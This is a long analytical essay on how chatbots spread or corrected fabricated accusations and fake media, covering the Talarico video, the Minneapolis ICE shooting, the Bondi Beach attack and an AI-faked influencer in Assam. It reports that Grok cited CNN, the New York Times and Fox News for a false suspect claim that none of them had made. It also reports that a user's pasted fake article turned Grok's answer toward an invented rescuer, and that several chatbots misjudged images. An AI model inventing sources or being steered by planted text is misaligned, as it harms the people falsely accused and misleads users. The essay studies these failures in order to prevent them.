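The test closest to the problem of impersonated accusers took place in April 2025. Storm-1516 had released a video of a man posing as a real resident of the French Caribbean, who alleged that a relative had had an affair with President Emmanuel Macron. NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether the real man had said this. Five repeated the claim as fact, including the French chatbot Le Chat, which began its answer with "Yes", followed by his name. The other six debunked the claim. Huet and colleagues treat this as a falsehood about Macron, but it was equally a falsehood about the man, who by all available evidence never said it.

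These figures are mainly of historical interest because developers have since replaced the models several times. They also don't form a trend, since the claims and chatbots differed from test to test. The prompts all concern known falsehoods, so the percentages are a poor measure of how often ordinary users encounter one. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells AI companies a product for blocking such claims.

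The three most recent failures, over Talarico in October 2026, show that products from two of the largest developers could still repeat a Storm-1516 fake a day after its release, and a month after both companies had announced safeguards for the midterm elections. They do not establish a failure rate. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, had more reassuring results with older falsehoods. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in tests between February and August 2026, chatbots consistently rejected familiar claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud, though most could not identify AI-made media. Data voids would explain the difference, since fact-checkers have spent years rebutting the familiar claims.

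### Questions about the former student

Fact-checks supply the missing information within days, but they also tie the former student's name to the story. Lead Stories put his name in its headline, which helps people who search for him find the correction but also means that a search for him will probably bring up the accusation for years. The man in the Walz case told the Post he feared this.

Suppose a user enters the Texas man's name and asks only, "Who is this?" In the Pikesville case, the better default for questions about the principal's colleague, whom the fake voice seemed to be addressing, was to leave the recording out. In the first weeks after the Talarico video, the assistant has more reason to mention the fabrication. Few people besides friends and acquaintances would normally look this man up, so most people asking have probably seen the video, and many may believe he made the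 accusation. A brief unprompted mention would correct them and expose few newcomers to the story. A few years later, the typical user is more likely to be an employer or a new neighbour who has never heard of it, and the assistant should go back to leaving it out unless the user asks about it.

Even in those first weeks, the assistant can't tell from a name alone which person the user means. The Danish military told NewsGuard that several of its employees shared the invented F-16 instructor's name and had nothing to do with the story. A safe answer about the Texas man would be that a fabricated video used the name of a real former student of Talarico's, that the former student did not make the accusation, and that other people have the same name.

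## A false name for a masked agent in Minneapolis

In January 2026, strangers abused two men in different American states because both had a name that people had attached to an AI-generated face. Unlike the makers of the Walz and Talarico videos, who set out to deceive, many of the people who spread the Minneapolis fake seem to have been trying to identify a real federal agent and to have believed that software could show them his face.

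### From the shooting to the agent's name

On the morning of 7 January, an agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her car. Bystanders filmed the shooting. The agent wore a mask over the lower half of his face, and the government did not release his name.

People on X soon began uploading frames from the footage to Grok, the chatbot built into the site, and asking it to remove the agent's mask. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that Grok did so. One version showed the agent smiling, and another showed him with both hands on his phone. Duke (2026), in *Fact Check*, found a post whose caption said, "I asked Grok to remove his mask." Another post asked whether anyone had seen the man, without explaining that Grok had removed the mask.

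By late that evening, people were sharing the face with a name attached, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, documented a Facebook post that gave readers a phone number and urged them to demand that the county prosecute the man.

Nobody has established where the name came from. Hillis (2026) reports for the fact-checking site Misbar that Renée DiResta, a disinformation researcher, thinks people probably ran the generated face through a reverse image search, which returned the wrong man. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026) also suggests face searches were the source, but notes that the head of the Minneapolis newspaper has the same name and that the rumour may have started with him. DiResta's account seems more likely, because another man with the name, a gun-shop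 owner in Springfield, Missouri, resembles the generated face.

The gun-shop owner woke on 8 January to find his Facebook page full of accusations. He told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota, and told a local newspaper that he had spent the previous day at his shop or at home. Meta removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal. The other man is the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. Hillis quotes a post proposing to find his address, and other people accused his newspaper of hiding the truth. The paper blamed a "coordinated online disinformation campaign", but the fact-checks do not show that anyone coordinated the posts.

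That same day, the Star Tribune became the first outlet to name the actual agent. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had mentioned that a vehicle had dragged him in an earlier incident. Court records from a June 2025 case named the officer a driver had dragged, and a law enforcement source confirmed that he was the shooter, according to the Star Tribune story syndicated by ArcaMax. The Intercept's *ICE Agent Who Shot Renee Nicole Good Identified as Jonathan Ross* (2026) supported the identification with public records and a photograph from his father's Facebook page. Gizmodo added the name to its article within about 30 hours of the shooting.

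### Why software cannot take off a mask

A photograph of a masked man shows little of his mouth and jaw beyond a rough outline. An image model fills the gap by inpainting, which means generating a plausible replacement for a missing part of a picture. From its training photographs, the model has learned roughly how probable each lower face is given the visible upper face, written p(hidden | visible). To "remove" a mask, it draws one lower face from that distribution, so a second attempt can produce a different one.

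The invented half of the face can't be new evidence about the agent. It depends on the visible pixels, the user's instructions, what the model learned from other faces, and chance. Only the visible pixels came from the agent, and anyone watching the video could already see them. A celebrity could be an exception, because the model might have learned the whole face in training.

Even so, Gizmodo goes too far in calling the result about as useful as a random photo from the internet. The uncovered half of the face is real, so some likeness survives. Cooper and Farid (2026) measured how much in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*. Prompted partly by the Minneapolis case, they removed the lower half of the face from 400 photos and had ChatGPT and Gemini complete them. Grok completed 80. A face recognition system then compared each result with the original, on a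 scale from -1 to 1.

Two real photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of two different people of the same race and gender scored 0.04. The completed faces averaged 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Grok and 0.52 for Gemini, so they were closer to the right person than a stranger's face would be, but well short of a normal match. On photographs of 91 US senators wearing real masks, ChatGPT averaged 0.41 and Gemini 0.37. Scores also varied by attempt, ranging from 0.29 to 0.54 when ChatGPT unmasked one senator 100 times.

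Anyone using such a face to search for a name has to choose the minimum score that counts as a match. Lowering it brings in more strangers but misses the right person less often. The first two columns below give Cooper and Farid's results for the senators, and the third shows what those results would imply for a search through a million strangers.

| Chance that a stranger matches | Chance of missing the right person | Strangers matched in a million |
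|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 52.3% | 1 |

The third column is rough because it assumes that generated faces match strangers as often as real photographs do, but it shows why a convincing lookalike is weak evidence. Even the strictest cut-off would wrongly match about one face in a million, and it would miss the right person more than half the time. If the agent's photograph isn't in the collection, any match will be to the wrong person.

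Better models may narrow the gap, but the hidden part of the face would still be a guess. *Face Inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models* (Santos, Santiago and Marques, 2026) tries to preserve identity by giving the model a numerical description of the target's face from a recognition system. Nobody trying to unmask the agent had such a description of his whole face.

A generated face can also make people doubt the truth later. After Charlie Kirk's killing in September 2025, people used AI to "enhance" photographs of the suspect. Gizmodo reports that when police arrested a man, his mugshot confused some people because it looked nothing like the altered pictures.

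### One name, several people

The false name was more persuasive because some true facts about the men with that name seemed to fit the shooter. The gun-shop owner had served 23 years in the Army National Guard, and the publisher works in Minnesota. Someone who combined facts by name alone could describe the shooter as a Minnesotan with military training who sells guns, though no such person exists. A user who checked any of those details would find a real source for it, which could make the accusation look verified too.

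A correction can go wrong in the same way. "He has never been to Minnesota" clears the gun-shop owner but is false of the publisher. An assistant therefore has to use occupation or location to identify which man each fact describes before it combines facts from different pages.

The agent's real name caused similar trouble. Police Magazine's *Mistaken Identity* (2026) reports that people harassed a small Ohio police department because one of its officers shares the name. The Independent repeated The Guardian's finding, from property and voter records, that a 46-year-old man with the agent's name lived in Minneapolis. The Intercept gave the agent's age as 43 and found an address for him outside the city, so the man in the records is probably someone else.

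A shared first name or web page can be enough to cause a misidentification. *FACT FOCUS* (Goldin, 2026) describes posts that presented photographs of a former wrestler, also called Renee, as pictures of Good. Other posts used a photograph of a woman who had appeared with Good in a university's announcement of poetry prizes. Good's photograph was the third in that announcement, so an assistant that retrieved it and matched her name to the first photograph could make the same mistake.

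### The Toronto banker

In Minneapolis, people attached a false name to a face that Grok had generated for the masked agent. After Kirk's killing four months earlier, Grok's replies had supported a name that people had put forward themselves.

The name belonged to a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto who resembled a man the police had briefly detained. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk’s shooter on social media* (2025), the rumour apparently began with an X account posing as a Fox affiliate in Nevada. Other users repeated it, citing "Fox". One post naming him as the killer drew nearly three million views.

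NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI 'Fact Checks' Spread False Claims* (2025) records that when users asked Grok whether the rumour was true, it replied that he was the alleged suspect "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". None of the three had reported this. The New York Times instead interviewed the banker, who said he had been in Toronto. Grok draws on posts from X, so the fake affiliate may explain the mention of Fox News, but nothing comparable explains the mentions of CNN and the New York Times.

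The word "alleged" did little to soften the reply, because the invented reports made it look as if serious newsrooms had checked the claim. An assistant should cite an outlet for an accusation only if it has retrieved a page where that outlet makes the accusation about the same person. Grok could have avoided the error, since some of its other replies called the connection unconfirmed or discredited. Which of these answers a user got seems to have been a matter of chance.

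The banker deleted his social media accounts, although he had used them to support people with a rare form of arthritis.

### While nobody has confirmed a name

On the evening of 7 January, an assistant might have received two requests about the Minneapolis agent. One was to remove his mask in a picture. The assistant should have declined and explained that the face would be invented. Labelling the picture as AI-generated would not have been enough, because the next person to post it could leave the label out.

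The other request was to say whether the agent was the man named in the posts. A good answer that evening would have been:

> I can't find an official statement or news report that names the agent. His face is covered in the videos of the shooting, so the pictures of him without a mask appear to be AI-generated. I haven't found any evidence that the name in these posts is his, and more than one person has that name.

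The assistant doesn't say the name is wrong, because nobody had checked it yet. It also doesn't list people with that name, because an angry user could message them. Asking a chatbot would not have settled whether the picture was real. When Gizmodo asked Gemini about one of the fakes, the response was that it was probably a real photograph.

### After the debunking

By the next morning, the gun-shop owner had denied any involvement, the newspaper had put out its statement, and fact-checkers had traced the pictures to the footage of the masked agent. If a user asked about the gun-shop owner specifically, the assistant could now be much firmer:

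> No, he has no connection with the shooting. He says he was in Missouri that day and has never worked for ICE. The picture that looks like him is AI-generated. No official or news organisation has publicly named the agent yet.

This evidence cleared two men, but it didn't yet prove that the agent had a different name. If a user gave only the name, the assistant could say that people had wrongly accused at least two men with that name, without saying where they work.

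The last sentence of the answer matters because a user who learns that one suspect is innocent will naturally want another name. An assistant that tried to help by offering the next most popular one on X could spread another false accusation.

### After news organisations named the agent

Once several newsrooms had identified the agent from court records and other evidence, "nobody has named him" was out of date. To the question "Who shot Renee Good?", an assistant can now answer:

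News organisations including the Minnesota Star Tribune and the Associated Press identified the agent as Jonathan Ross, an ICE officer. Federal officials said he fired in self-defence. Good's family, which says the shooting was unjustified, sued Ross and the US government in October 2026.

The answer leaves out the false name, because the user didn't ask about it and repeating it would tie the two innocent men to the killing again. If a user does ask about that name, the assistant can now say that it is wrong and give the right one. The assistant also shouldn't describe the fake face as a picture of Ross.

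Attributing the name to news organisations also avoids repeating an error in the coverage. Hillis writes that Tricia McLaughlin, a spokeswoman for the Department of Homeland Security, confirmed the agent's identity. But Tuquero quotes her telling PolitiFact, "We are not going to expose the name of this officer." The department had confirmed only that he was the officer a driver had dragged in June, which let reporters work out his name.

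The answer says "shot" rather than "murdered" because nobody disputes that the agent fired, but whether the shooting was lawful is contested. The Associated Press's *Renee Good’s family sues U.S. government and immigration officials over her killing* (2026) reports that the family alleges excessive force. The AP's own analysis of the videos found that he fired his first shot from in front of the car and two more from beside it as it turned away.

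An assistant can easily miss the change from one stage to the next. Gizmodo added the agent's name in an update at the top of its article but left the original text below, which still said that nobody had publicly identified the shooter. An assistant that retrieves only a passage from the middle may repeat that outdated statement. During a fast-moving event, it should search again for each new question and say how recent its information is.

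### Why the agent's name is different

The agent killed someone while using government powers. The public has a strong interest in knowing who he is, because people can then look into his record, ask whether his superiors acted properly, and take him to court. ProPublica, writing about a later shooting by immigration agents in Minneapolis, argues that masks and official secrecy deprive the public of one of its main ways to hold officers to account. The gun-shop owner used no government powers. Knowing his name doesn't help anyone understand Good's death, and spreading it only exposes him to more abuse. The publisher is a public figure, and people may fairly criticise his newspaper, but he had no more to do with the shooting than the gun-shop owner did.

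Federal officials objected to naming the agent at all. The Department of Homeland Security told Gizmodo that the Star Tribune should delete its story. Pearce's *ICE Agent Involved In Renee Good Shooting In Hiding After Death Threats* reports that Tom Homan, the White House border czar, later said the agent was in hiding after death threats against him and his family. Federal agents also delivered a warning notice to a woman over an Instagram post about him. According to WNYC's *Man sues DHS after agents tracked him down*, she told NPR she believed they meant a post that called for his indictment and repeated his name after the Star Tribune had published it.

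The threats are a good reason for an assistant to withhold his address, licence plate and information about his relatives, even if it can find them. They are a weaker reason to withhold his name, which major news organisations have published and which now appears among the defendants in a federal lawsuit. The assistant gets the name from those reports rather than from his face, so a developer's rule against recognising faces need not prevent it from answering.

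The public interest in naming the agent did not justify guessing before the evidence was available. Wrong guesses gave the public no information about the agent and harmed men who had nothing to do with the shooting.

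## The Bondi Beach survivor and the invented rescuer

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen opened fire on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people and wounding dozens. People then used fakes to deny things that had really happened, whereas the fakes in Pikesville and Minneapolis led people to blame men for things they hadn't done. One picture seemed to show someone painting fake blood on a wounded survivor, and a website credited an invented man with disarming a gunman.

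### The picture of the survivor

The survivor, Arsen Ostrovsky, is an Israeli lawyer who had moved to Australia a couple of weeks before the shooting. AAP reports that a bullet grazed his head and opened a wound that reached his skull. A selfie of his bloodied face appeared on X about two hours later, and Nine News interviewed him at the beach with his head bandaged.

The fake image shows a man who looks like Ostrovsky sitting on the ground and smiling while a woman paints his face red on what seems to be a film set. Many people who shared it called him a "crisis actor", meaning someone paid to pose as a victim. The next night the image appeared on Pravda, a Russian disinformation site, as Taouk, Workman and Hair (2025) report in *Racist and antisemitic false information spreads online following Bondi Beach terrorism attack*. A screenshot beside it showed a detection tool's verdict that the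 image was "100 per cent human".

The strongest technical evidence against the picture was SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools put into the pixels of their images. Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* (2025) reports that Google's reverse image search flagged the picture as made with Google AI, and Taouk and colleagues got the same result from Google's detector. The picture had visible flaws, such as unreadable writing on the T-shirt, a malformed ear and, in an uncropped version, two cars merging in the background. It also didn't match the footage from that evening. Ostrovsky wore shorts in the television interview but trousers in the fake, and the bloodstains on his shirt were different.

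A second fake followed within days. The Israeli embassy had posted a photograph of Ostrovsky in hospital, and someone edited out his bandage and presented the result as a candid shot that exposed him. Elmas (2025), in *Wounded Bondi survivor again being targeted with AI-generated images*, found the original and noticed that a coil in a cord behind his head was missing from the fake. When AAP's fact-checkers asked Gemini to remove the bandage from the original, it produced a strikingly similar picture. The fake also had a SynthID watermark.

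Chatbots did much worse than the fact-checkers. Gizmodo's *AI Image Falsely Suggests Bondi Beach Terror Attack Was Staged* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot all judged the first fake to be a real photograph. ChatGPT cited its "natural human anatomy", although the make-up artist seems to have an extra finger. ChatGPT and Claude said the image showed a film set and did not accuse Ostrovsky of anything. But X users posted ChatGPT's replies as proof that the picture was genuine, so its mistake about the image was used to support an accusation against him.

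Grok told users that the fake was "consistent with a real photo", according to Full Fact, and called the survivor's authentic photograph "staged" or "fake", according to an AFP report in The Standard. Anyone who trusted both replies would have concluded that the survivor had faked his injury.

### How the invented rescuer got a biography

At about 6:45 that evening, a bystander named Ahmed al Ahmed took a gun from one of the attackers. By about 11 p.m., according to the news site Indicator, the television network 7News had identified him, and experts had publicly flagged a fake news site that credited someone else with disarming the attacker.

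That site called itself The Daily, and its address resembled that of a real outlet, The Daily Aus. It published an "exclusive interview" with Edward Crabtree, a 43-year-old IT professional from Bondi, from his hospital bed. Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, found that the site was registered on the day of the attack. The Daily's article put the shooting at 2:47 p.m. on Saturday, but it began at 6:40 p.m. on Sunday. It also described Crabtree pinning the gunman to the ground, but in the video Ahmed points the gun at the man, who walks away. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* adds that the reporter's photograph changed every time the page reloaded.

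The Australian technology publication Information Age traced how the story got into Grok's answers. Two X users objected to a post celebrating Ahmed's bravery as representative of Islam. One asked Grok for the hero's real name, and it correctly replied that he was Ahmed. The other then gave Grok the contents of the fake article, and it changed its answer to Crabtree. It stated as fact that the prime minister had visited Crabtree and that he was in line for the Cross of Valour, an Australian bravery award. It also gave a death toll of four.

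Grok gave the biography to other users too. It described Crabtree as a "43-year-old Sydney IT professional" and mentioned him to someone who had asked about making a children's book. His age, job and hospital interview all came from one page, so they added no evidence, though details like these make a story look well researched. Some would have seemed to check out, because Ahmed was also 43 and in hospital with gunshot wounds.

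Grok gave its first false answer early on Monday morning, hours after 7News had named Ahmed. There was little reliable information online about the name "Edward Crabtree", but there was some about who had disarmed the gunman. An assistant that searched for the event instead of relying on the user's text would probably have found the right man.

Users kept correcting Grok, and its answers gradually improved. When Information Age asked who had tackled the gunman, Grok named Ahmed and explained that the false name came from The Daily. It still credited Crabtree in some other conversations, presumably because a correction in one thread doesn't carry over to others.

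Grok made other errors that denied Ahmed credit for the rescue. It described the genuine video as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree and suggested it might be staged. It misidentified him in a photograph as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas and cited CNN, much as it had invented news reports about the Toronto banker.

### How well chatbots recognise synthetic media

Chatbots had called fake images authentic before Bondi. In November 2025, *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) described a picture that seemed to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker wanted in a corruption case, in Portugal. Google's AI Mode told users that it was authentic. AFP tracked down the maker, a web developer who had generated it "for fun" with Google's image tool, Nano Banana. Gemini and Copilot also said that a fake photograph of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir was real, although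 Gemini had generated it.

NewsGuard ran a more systematic test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. For *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) made 20 Sora videos of false claims, removed the visible Sora logo with a free tool, and asked each chatbot "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". The chatbots failed to recognise the videos as fake 78% to 95% of the time. When the logo was left in, Gemini never failed, ChatGPT failed 7.5% of the time and Grok 30%. The chatbots seem to have relied mostly on reading the logo, and Grok misread it in one clip, which it attributed to a nonexistent "Sora News".

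NewsGuard counted refusals to answer as failures in these rates, although "I can't tell" is far better than "this is real". All 20 videos were fake, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have scored perfectly. The chatbots also rarely said that they couldn't detect AI-generated content, which may be more worrying than the failure rates. They did so in only 2.5% to 13% of tests, though an OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't detect it.

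Developers have released stronger models since then, but there is less evidence about them. In Full Fact's 2026 trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and labelled real footage of a market fire AI-generated, even after the fact-check came out.

Specialised detection tools also make that mistake. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, gave five tools 15 authentic news photographs from the Iran war. The tools called real photographs AI-generated in 10 of 75 checks. ScamAI did so for six of the 15 photographs. Sightengine made no such errors, but it caught only five of 15 photographs that NewsGuard had altered heavily enough to change their meaning. The Quint reports that Sightengine rated the Bondi fake 97% likely to be AI-generated, while Gizmodo got 9% from what appears to be the same tool.

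If most of the pictures people check are real, a false alarm rate of 13.33% can make most of the tool's alarms wrong. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 pictures are fake. The tool would flag about 127 of the 950 real ones, so even if it caught every fake, 127 of its 177 alarms, or 72%, would be wrong. The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports separate tests by The New York Times, which found such tools helpful but not accurate enough for complete confidence.

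### Watermarks, visible flaws and sources

A positive SynthID result is strong evidence that one of Google's tools made or edited an image, but Google told Full Fact that the result can't show which. If someone had used Gemini to brighten Ostrovsky's real selfie, the brightened copy could have had the same watermark as the fake, and people could have cited the watermark as proof that he was lying. A negative result shows much less, because another company's generator may have made the image.

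Something similar has already happened with a detection tool. In 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours of his death. Hive rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and users cited the score as proof that he was dead. Blachez and colleagues think the high score resulted from a filter or light edit that blurred the background. Other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was genuine.

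Visual inspection can expose a careless fake, but it can't show that a picture is real. Many people saw a cropped version of the Bondi image without its worst errors, and newer generators make fewer such errors. Real photographs can also look wrong. The head of one detection company told NewsGuard that blur, high contrast and compression can make a tool flag a genuine image, and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. Hany Farid similarly blamed compression for the warped mouth in the Walz video.

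Source tracing means looking for evidence outside the picture, such as an original version, other recordings of the same scene, or the registration date of a website. It is slower, but it can establish that a real picture is real. The television interview supports Ostrovsky's selfie in a way that inspecting its pixels could not. Tracing has limits too. Elmas reports that nobody knows who made the fakes of Ostrovsky, and their appearance on a Russian site doesn't show that Russia made them. Chatbots are also poor at tracing. Eugenio and colleagues describe a 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center in which none of seven chatbots correctly identified the provenance of ten photojournalists' pictures.

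So an assistant should not declare an image real or fake just by looking at it. It can report a positive watermark check, point out a flaw that the user can verify, and search for the original. It also shouldn't say "I can't tell" when good evidence is available. Saying that about Ostrovsky's selfie, after a television crew had filmed his injuries, would have given the conspiracy theory undeserved support.

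### Whom each mistake harms

An assistant that calls a fake real usually harms the person it accuses, while one that calls a real recording fake harms the people whose suffering was recorded and may help whoever caused it. DIYPhotography's *This Is Why We Still Can’t Trust AI Image Detectors 100%* relays a Guardian report that AI tools dismissed authentic photographs of graves in Minab, Iran. The tools accused nobody in the pictures, but they treated bereaved families' dead as an invention.

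A developer therefore can't solve the problem by making an assistant more suspicious of all images. That would protect some people from false accusations, but it would also make the assistant doubt people who have real evidence of what happened to them. Ostrovsky was harmed both by people believing a fake image and by people doubting a real one, since the fake was an attempt to discredit the real photograph.

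On 29 June 2026, he described the effects to the royal commission that Australia set up after the attack. The Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion's *Hearing Day 1* (2026) lists his witness statement, the selfie and the fakes among its exhibits. Stephenson's *Bondi Royal Commission* reports that the survivor learned of the fakes on his way into surgery and called the abuse that followed "a relentless tsunami of Jew hatred online". Ynet's *‘Covered in ketchup’* quotes him as saying the campaign was trying to "completely erase my experience".

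Ostrovsky had trouble getting the material removed. He said Meta took down the fakes after he contacted an acquaintance who worked there, but he had not heard back from X or YouTube. The Nightly's *Elon Musk’s X slammed by Bondi commission for ‘double standards’* says that those two companies only confirmed receiving his reports. Kohn (2026) reports in *Content platforms grilled over online antisemitism* that a video calling him a crisis actor was still on YouTube that July.

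City Hub's *Royal Commission Examines YouTube Response To Bondi Attack Misinformation* reports that YouTube kept the video because its rules cover denying that an event or its deaths occurred, but not questioning whether one person was a victim. An assistant with a similar rule could confirm that the attack happened and still call a survivor's wound fake. Grok came close when it described the fake image as a picture of a make-up artist at work and added that mainstream reports confirmed the attack.

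The commission has postponed its final report, according to SBS News' *Antisemitism royal commission to report later than planned* (2026). Until the report comes out, an assistant should present Ostrovsky's statements about the abuse and the platforms as his testimony, not as the commission's findings. It can say plainly that the pictures are fake, because fact-checkers have independently shown this.

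### An answer about the survivor

Suppose a user uploads the first fake and asks, "Is this the Bondi survivor getting his fake blood put on?" A good answer today would be:

> No, this picture is fake. Arsen Ostrovsky suffered a real head wound in the Bondi Beach attack, and Nine News filmed him at the scene with a bandage on. Fact-checkers found Google's invisible AI watermark in the picture, and the bloodstains don't match the ones in the footage.

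In the answer, the assistant credits fact-checkers with the watermark check, because it shouldn't imply that it ran a check it has no tool for. It also says the wound was real, since a user could accept that this picture is fake and still suspect that the survivor staged the injury.

On the Monday night, before the fact-checks, the assistant would have had to be more cautious about the picture but not about the man:

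> I can't confirm where this picture came from, but it isn't good evidence that he faked his injury. Nine News interviewed him at the beach while his head was bandaged, and his clothes and the bloodstains in that footage don't match those in this picture.

The user mainly wants to know whether Ostrovsky was hurt, and the assistant can answer that without first settling how someone made the image.

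If the user asks only, "Tell me about Arsen Ostrovsky", the assistant can say that he is a lawyer who heads the Sydney office of the Australia/Israel & Jewish Affairs Council and survived the Bondi attack with a head wound. This answer contradicts the fake without mentioning it. The same approach doesn't work for the assistant principal in Maryland, because the truth in her case is that nothing happened, and the AI assistant can't say so without bringing up the recording.

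### An answer about the invented man

"Who is Edward Crabtree?" is an open name question too, but there is no private individual to protect by leaving the story out:

> A fake news website invented a man of that name and claimed he disarmed a gunman at Bondi Beach in December 2025. The real rescuer was Ahmed al Ahmed, a Sydney shop owner, who was in hospital with gunshot wounds. If you mean a different Edward Crabtree, could you tell me more about him?

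The answer names Ahmed because he is the person the story wronged. Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online* notes that officials have publicly identified him, so the assistant doesn't have to rely on the video alone. The answer calls him a "shop owner" without saying what he sold because EBU Spotlight says fruit and Atkinson says tobacco.

The last sentence allows that real people may have that name, since the evidence shows only that no Edward Crabtree disarmed the gunman. If a user asks who did, the assistant can name Ahmed and leave Crabtree out.

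## A woman in Assam whose face was used for an AI-made influencer

An Instagram account in India invented a woman, much as the fake news site in the Bondi case invented a man and his biography. But the face in the account's pictures belonged to a real person, a homemaker in the north-eastern state of Assam. The BBC's *Deepfake deception* calls her by the pseudonym "Sanchi".

### The account and the arrest

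Police say a former partner of Sanchi's made the account for revenge after a falling-out. The officer leading the investigation told the BBC that the man started by altering her private photographs and later used AI tools to generate new pictures and videos with her face. The Pulitzer Center's *Desi Faces, Foreign Servers* (2026) reports that the persona had an invented past, posted from cities across India and showed receipts for charitable donations. In 2025 a dance video and a composite picture with an American film actress went viral, and the account reached 1.4 million followers. Some people paid for explicit material.

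Indian news outlets profiled the influencer as a real woman and estimated her net worth. Grok described her as "an Indian model, activist, cosplayer, and content creator". Some people suspected that AI had generated her, but the police told the BBC that nobody had suggested she was based on a real person.

Sanchi doesn't use social media, and the account had blocked her family, so she learned of it only from news coverage. Her brother then filed a two-paragraph police complaint with printouts of the pictures. It named no suspect because the family didn't know who was responsible. Instagram gave the police information about the account's creator, Sanchi confirmed that she knew him, and officers arrested him on 12 July 2025. The BBC dates the complaint to the night before the arrest, while the Pulitzer Center dates it to nine days before, so it is safer for an assistant to say only that the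 complaint was filed in July 2025.

Police said he had earned about a million rupees from subscriptions. In The Week's *Assam Man held for posting morphed pornographic pics videos of woman online* (2025), a senior officer says the man began the account to harass Sanchi and kept going "as he got greedy".

No court had convicted him when the Pulitzer Center published its investigation in June 2026. He had been out on bail since September 2025 because the police missed a 60-day deadline for filing the charge sheet, which sets out the case against an accused person. The forensic results had not come back, and his father said somebody had framed him. An assistant should therefore attribute the claims about him to the police and check whether the status of the case has changed. It can state as fact that the influencer was fabricated.

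### Whether a correction needs her name

The BBC used a pseudonym, Sanchi, and the Pulitzer Center didn't name her. The Week's report calls her "the victim" and still tells readers what they need to know, which is that the pictures were fake and that the police had arrested a man and could explain how they traced him. Other outlets printed her real name.

Leaving out her name has a drawback. The Pulitzer Center reports that pornographic websites had indexed her real name by the time of the arrest, so a neighbour or employer who searches for it may find those pages. A correction that omits her name is unlikely to appear beside them. There was a similar reason to mention the recording in answers about the Maryland principal, since the police finding probably protected him better than silence.

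But the recording hurt the principal mainly because people believed it, whereas sexual images can hurt someone even when every viewer knows they are fake. The Pulitzer Center describes another woman from Assam, whom blackmailers threatened with AI-generated nudes. She told counsellors that she felt as if she had been "involved in something dirty", even though people may have suspected that the image was fake. In Sanchi's case, the debunking evidently did not end demand for explicit videos, since a Telegram channel carrying her real name and face shared links to some in August 2025, weeks after news of the arrest.

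Suppose an assistant gave Sanchi's full name and said that she never posed for the pictures and that a former partner made them with AI. If the police are right, this would be true and would clear her completely. But readers who had never heard of her would also learn that explicit pictures with her face exist, and they could search for them using her name.

People can expose a victim in this way while trying to help. After the rape and murder of a woman in Kolkata, people demanding justice used her name as a hashtag. A lawyer told the Indian fact-checking site BOOM that those using the hashtag might not intend to add to the family's pain, but that the law still needed some kind of prohibition. LiveLaw's *Disclosure Of Identity* explains that Indian law bars people from disclosing the identity of victims of sexual violence, though whether the ban covers AI-generated images is a separate question.

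A pseudonym only partly protects Sanchi, because the BBC's article also gives the accused man's name, her city and her occupation, and includes a picture credited to the account. Anyone who knew the couple could identify her from the man's name alone. That is a good reason for an assistant to leave his name out too, as is the lack of a conviction. The Week's report names neither of them.

### Contextual integrity

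A name that is harmless in a police file can be harmful in an AI assistant's answer. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why. It holds that privacy means information flows in ways that fit the norms of its setting, rather than secrecy or control over facts about oneself. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) uses the theory to show what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which older theories struggled to explain because the people being watched are already in view.

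*Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) gives the example of a mortgage application. A credit bureau may send the applicant's report to the bank because the applicant has signed a waiver. Sending the same report to a neighbour would violate the applicant's privacy.

Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* describes a flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, its type, and the condition on which it passes between them. In each flow below, the information is Sanchi's name together with the fact that someone made sexual images of her.

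| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police complaint | Her family | Investigating officers | They use it to find the maker |
| News report | A journalist | Anyone | An editor judges that publishing it serves the public |
| Chatbot's answer | An assistant | A stranger | The stranger asked |

The complaint fits the norms of its setting because the police needed to know who she was and ask her about the suspect. A news report that names her breaks a norm that the BBC followed. The chatbot's answer is harder to judge because few settled norms cover it, a gap that Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider call a lacuna. In such cases, they recommend asking who gains, who loses, whether that is fair, and whether the flow of information serves the purposes of the setting.

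A correction is meant to stop people believing something false, and for most readers it is enough to learn that the influencer never existed. Sanchi's name adds almost nothing for a stranger who wants to know whether the influencer was real, and nearly all the risk of sharing it falls on Sanchi, who did nothing to attract attention.

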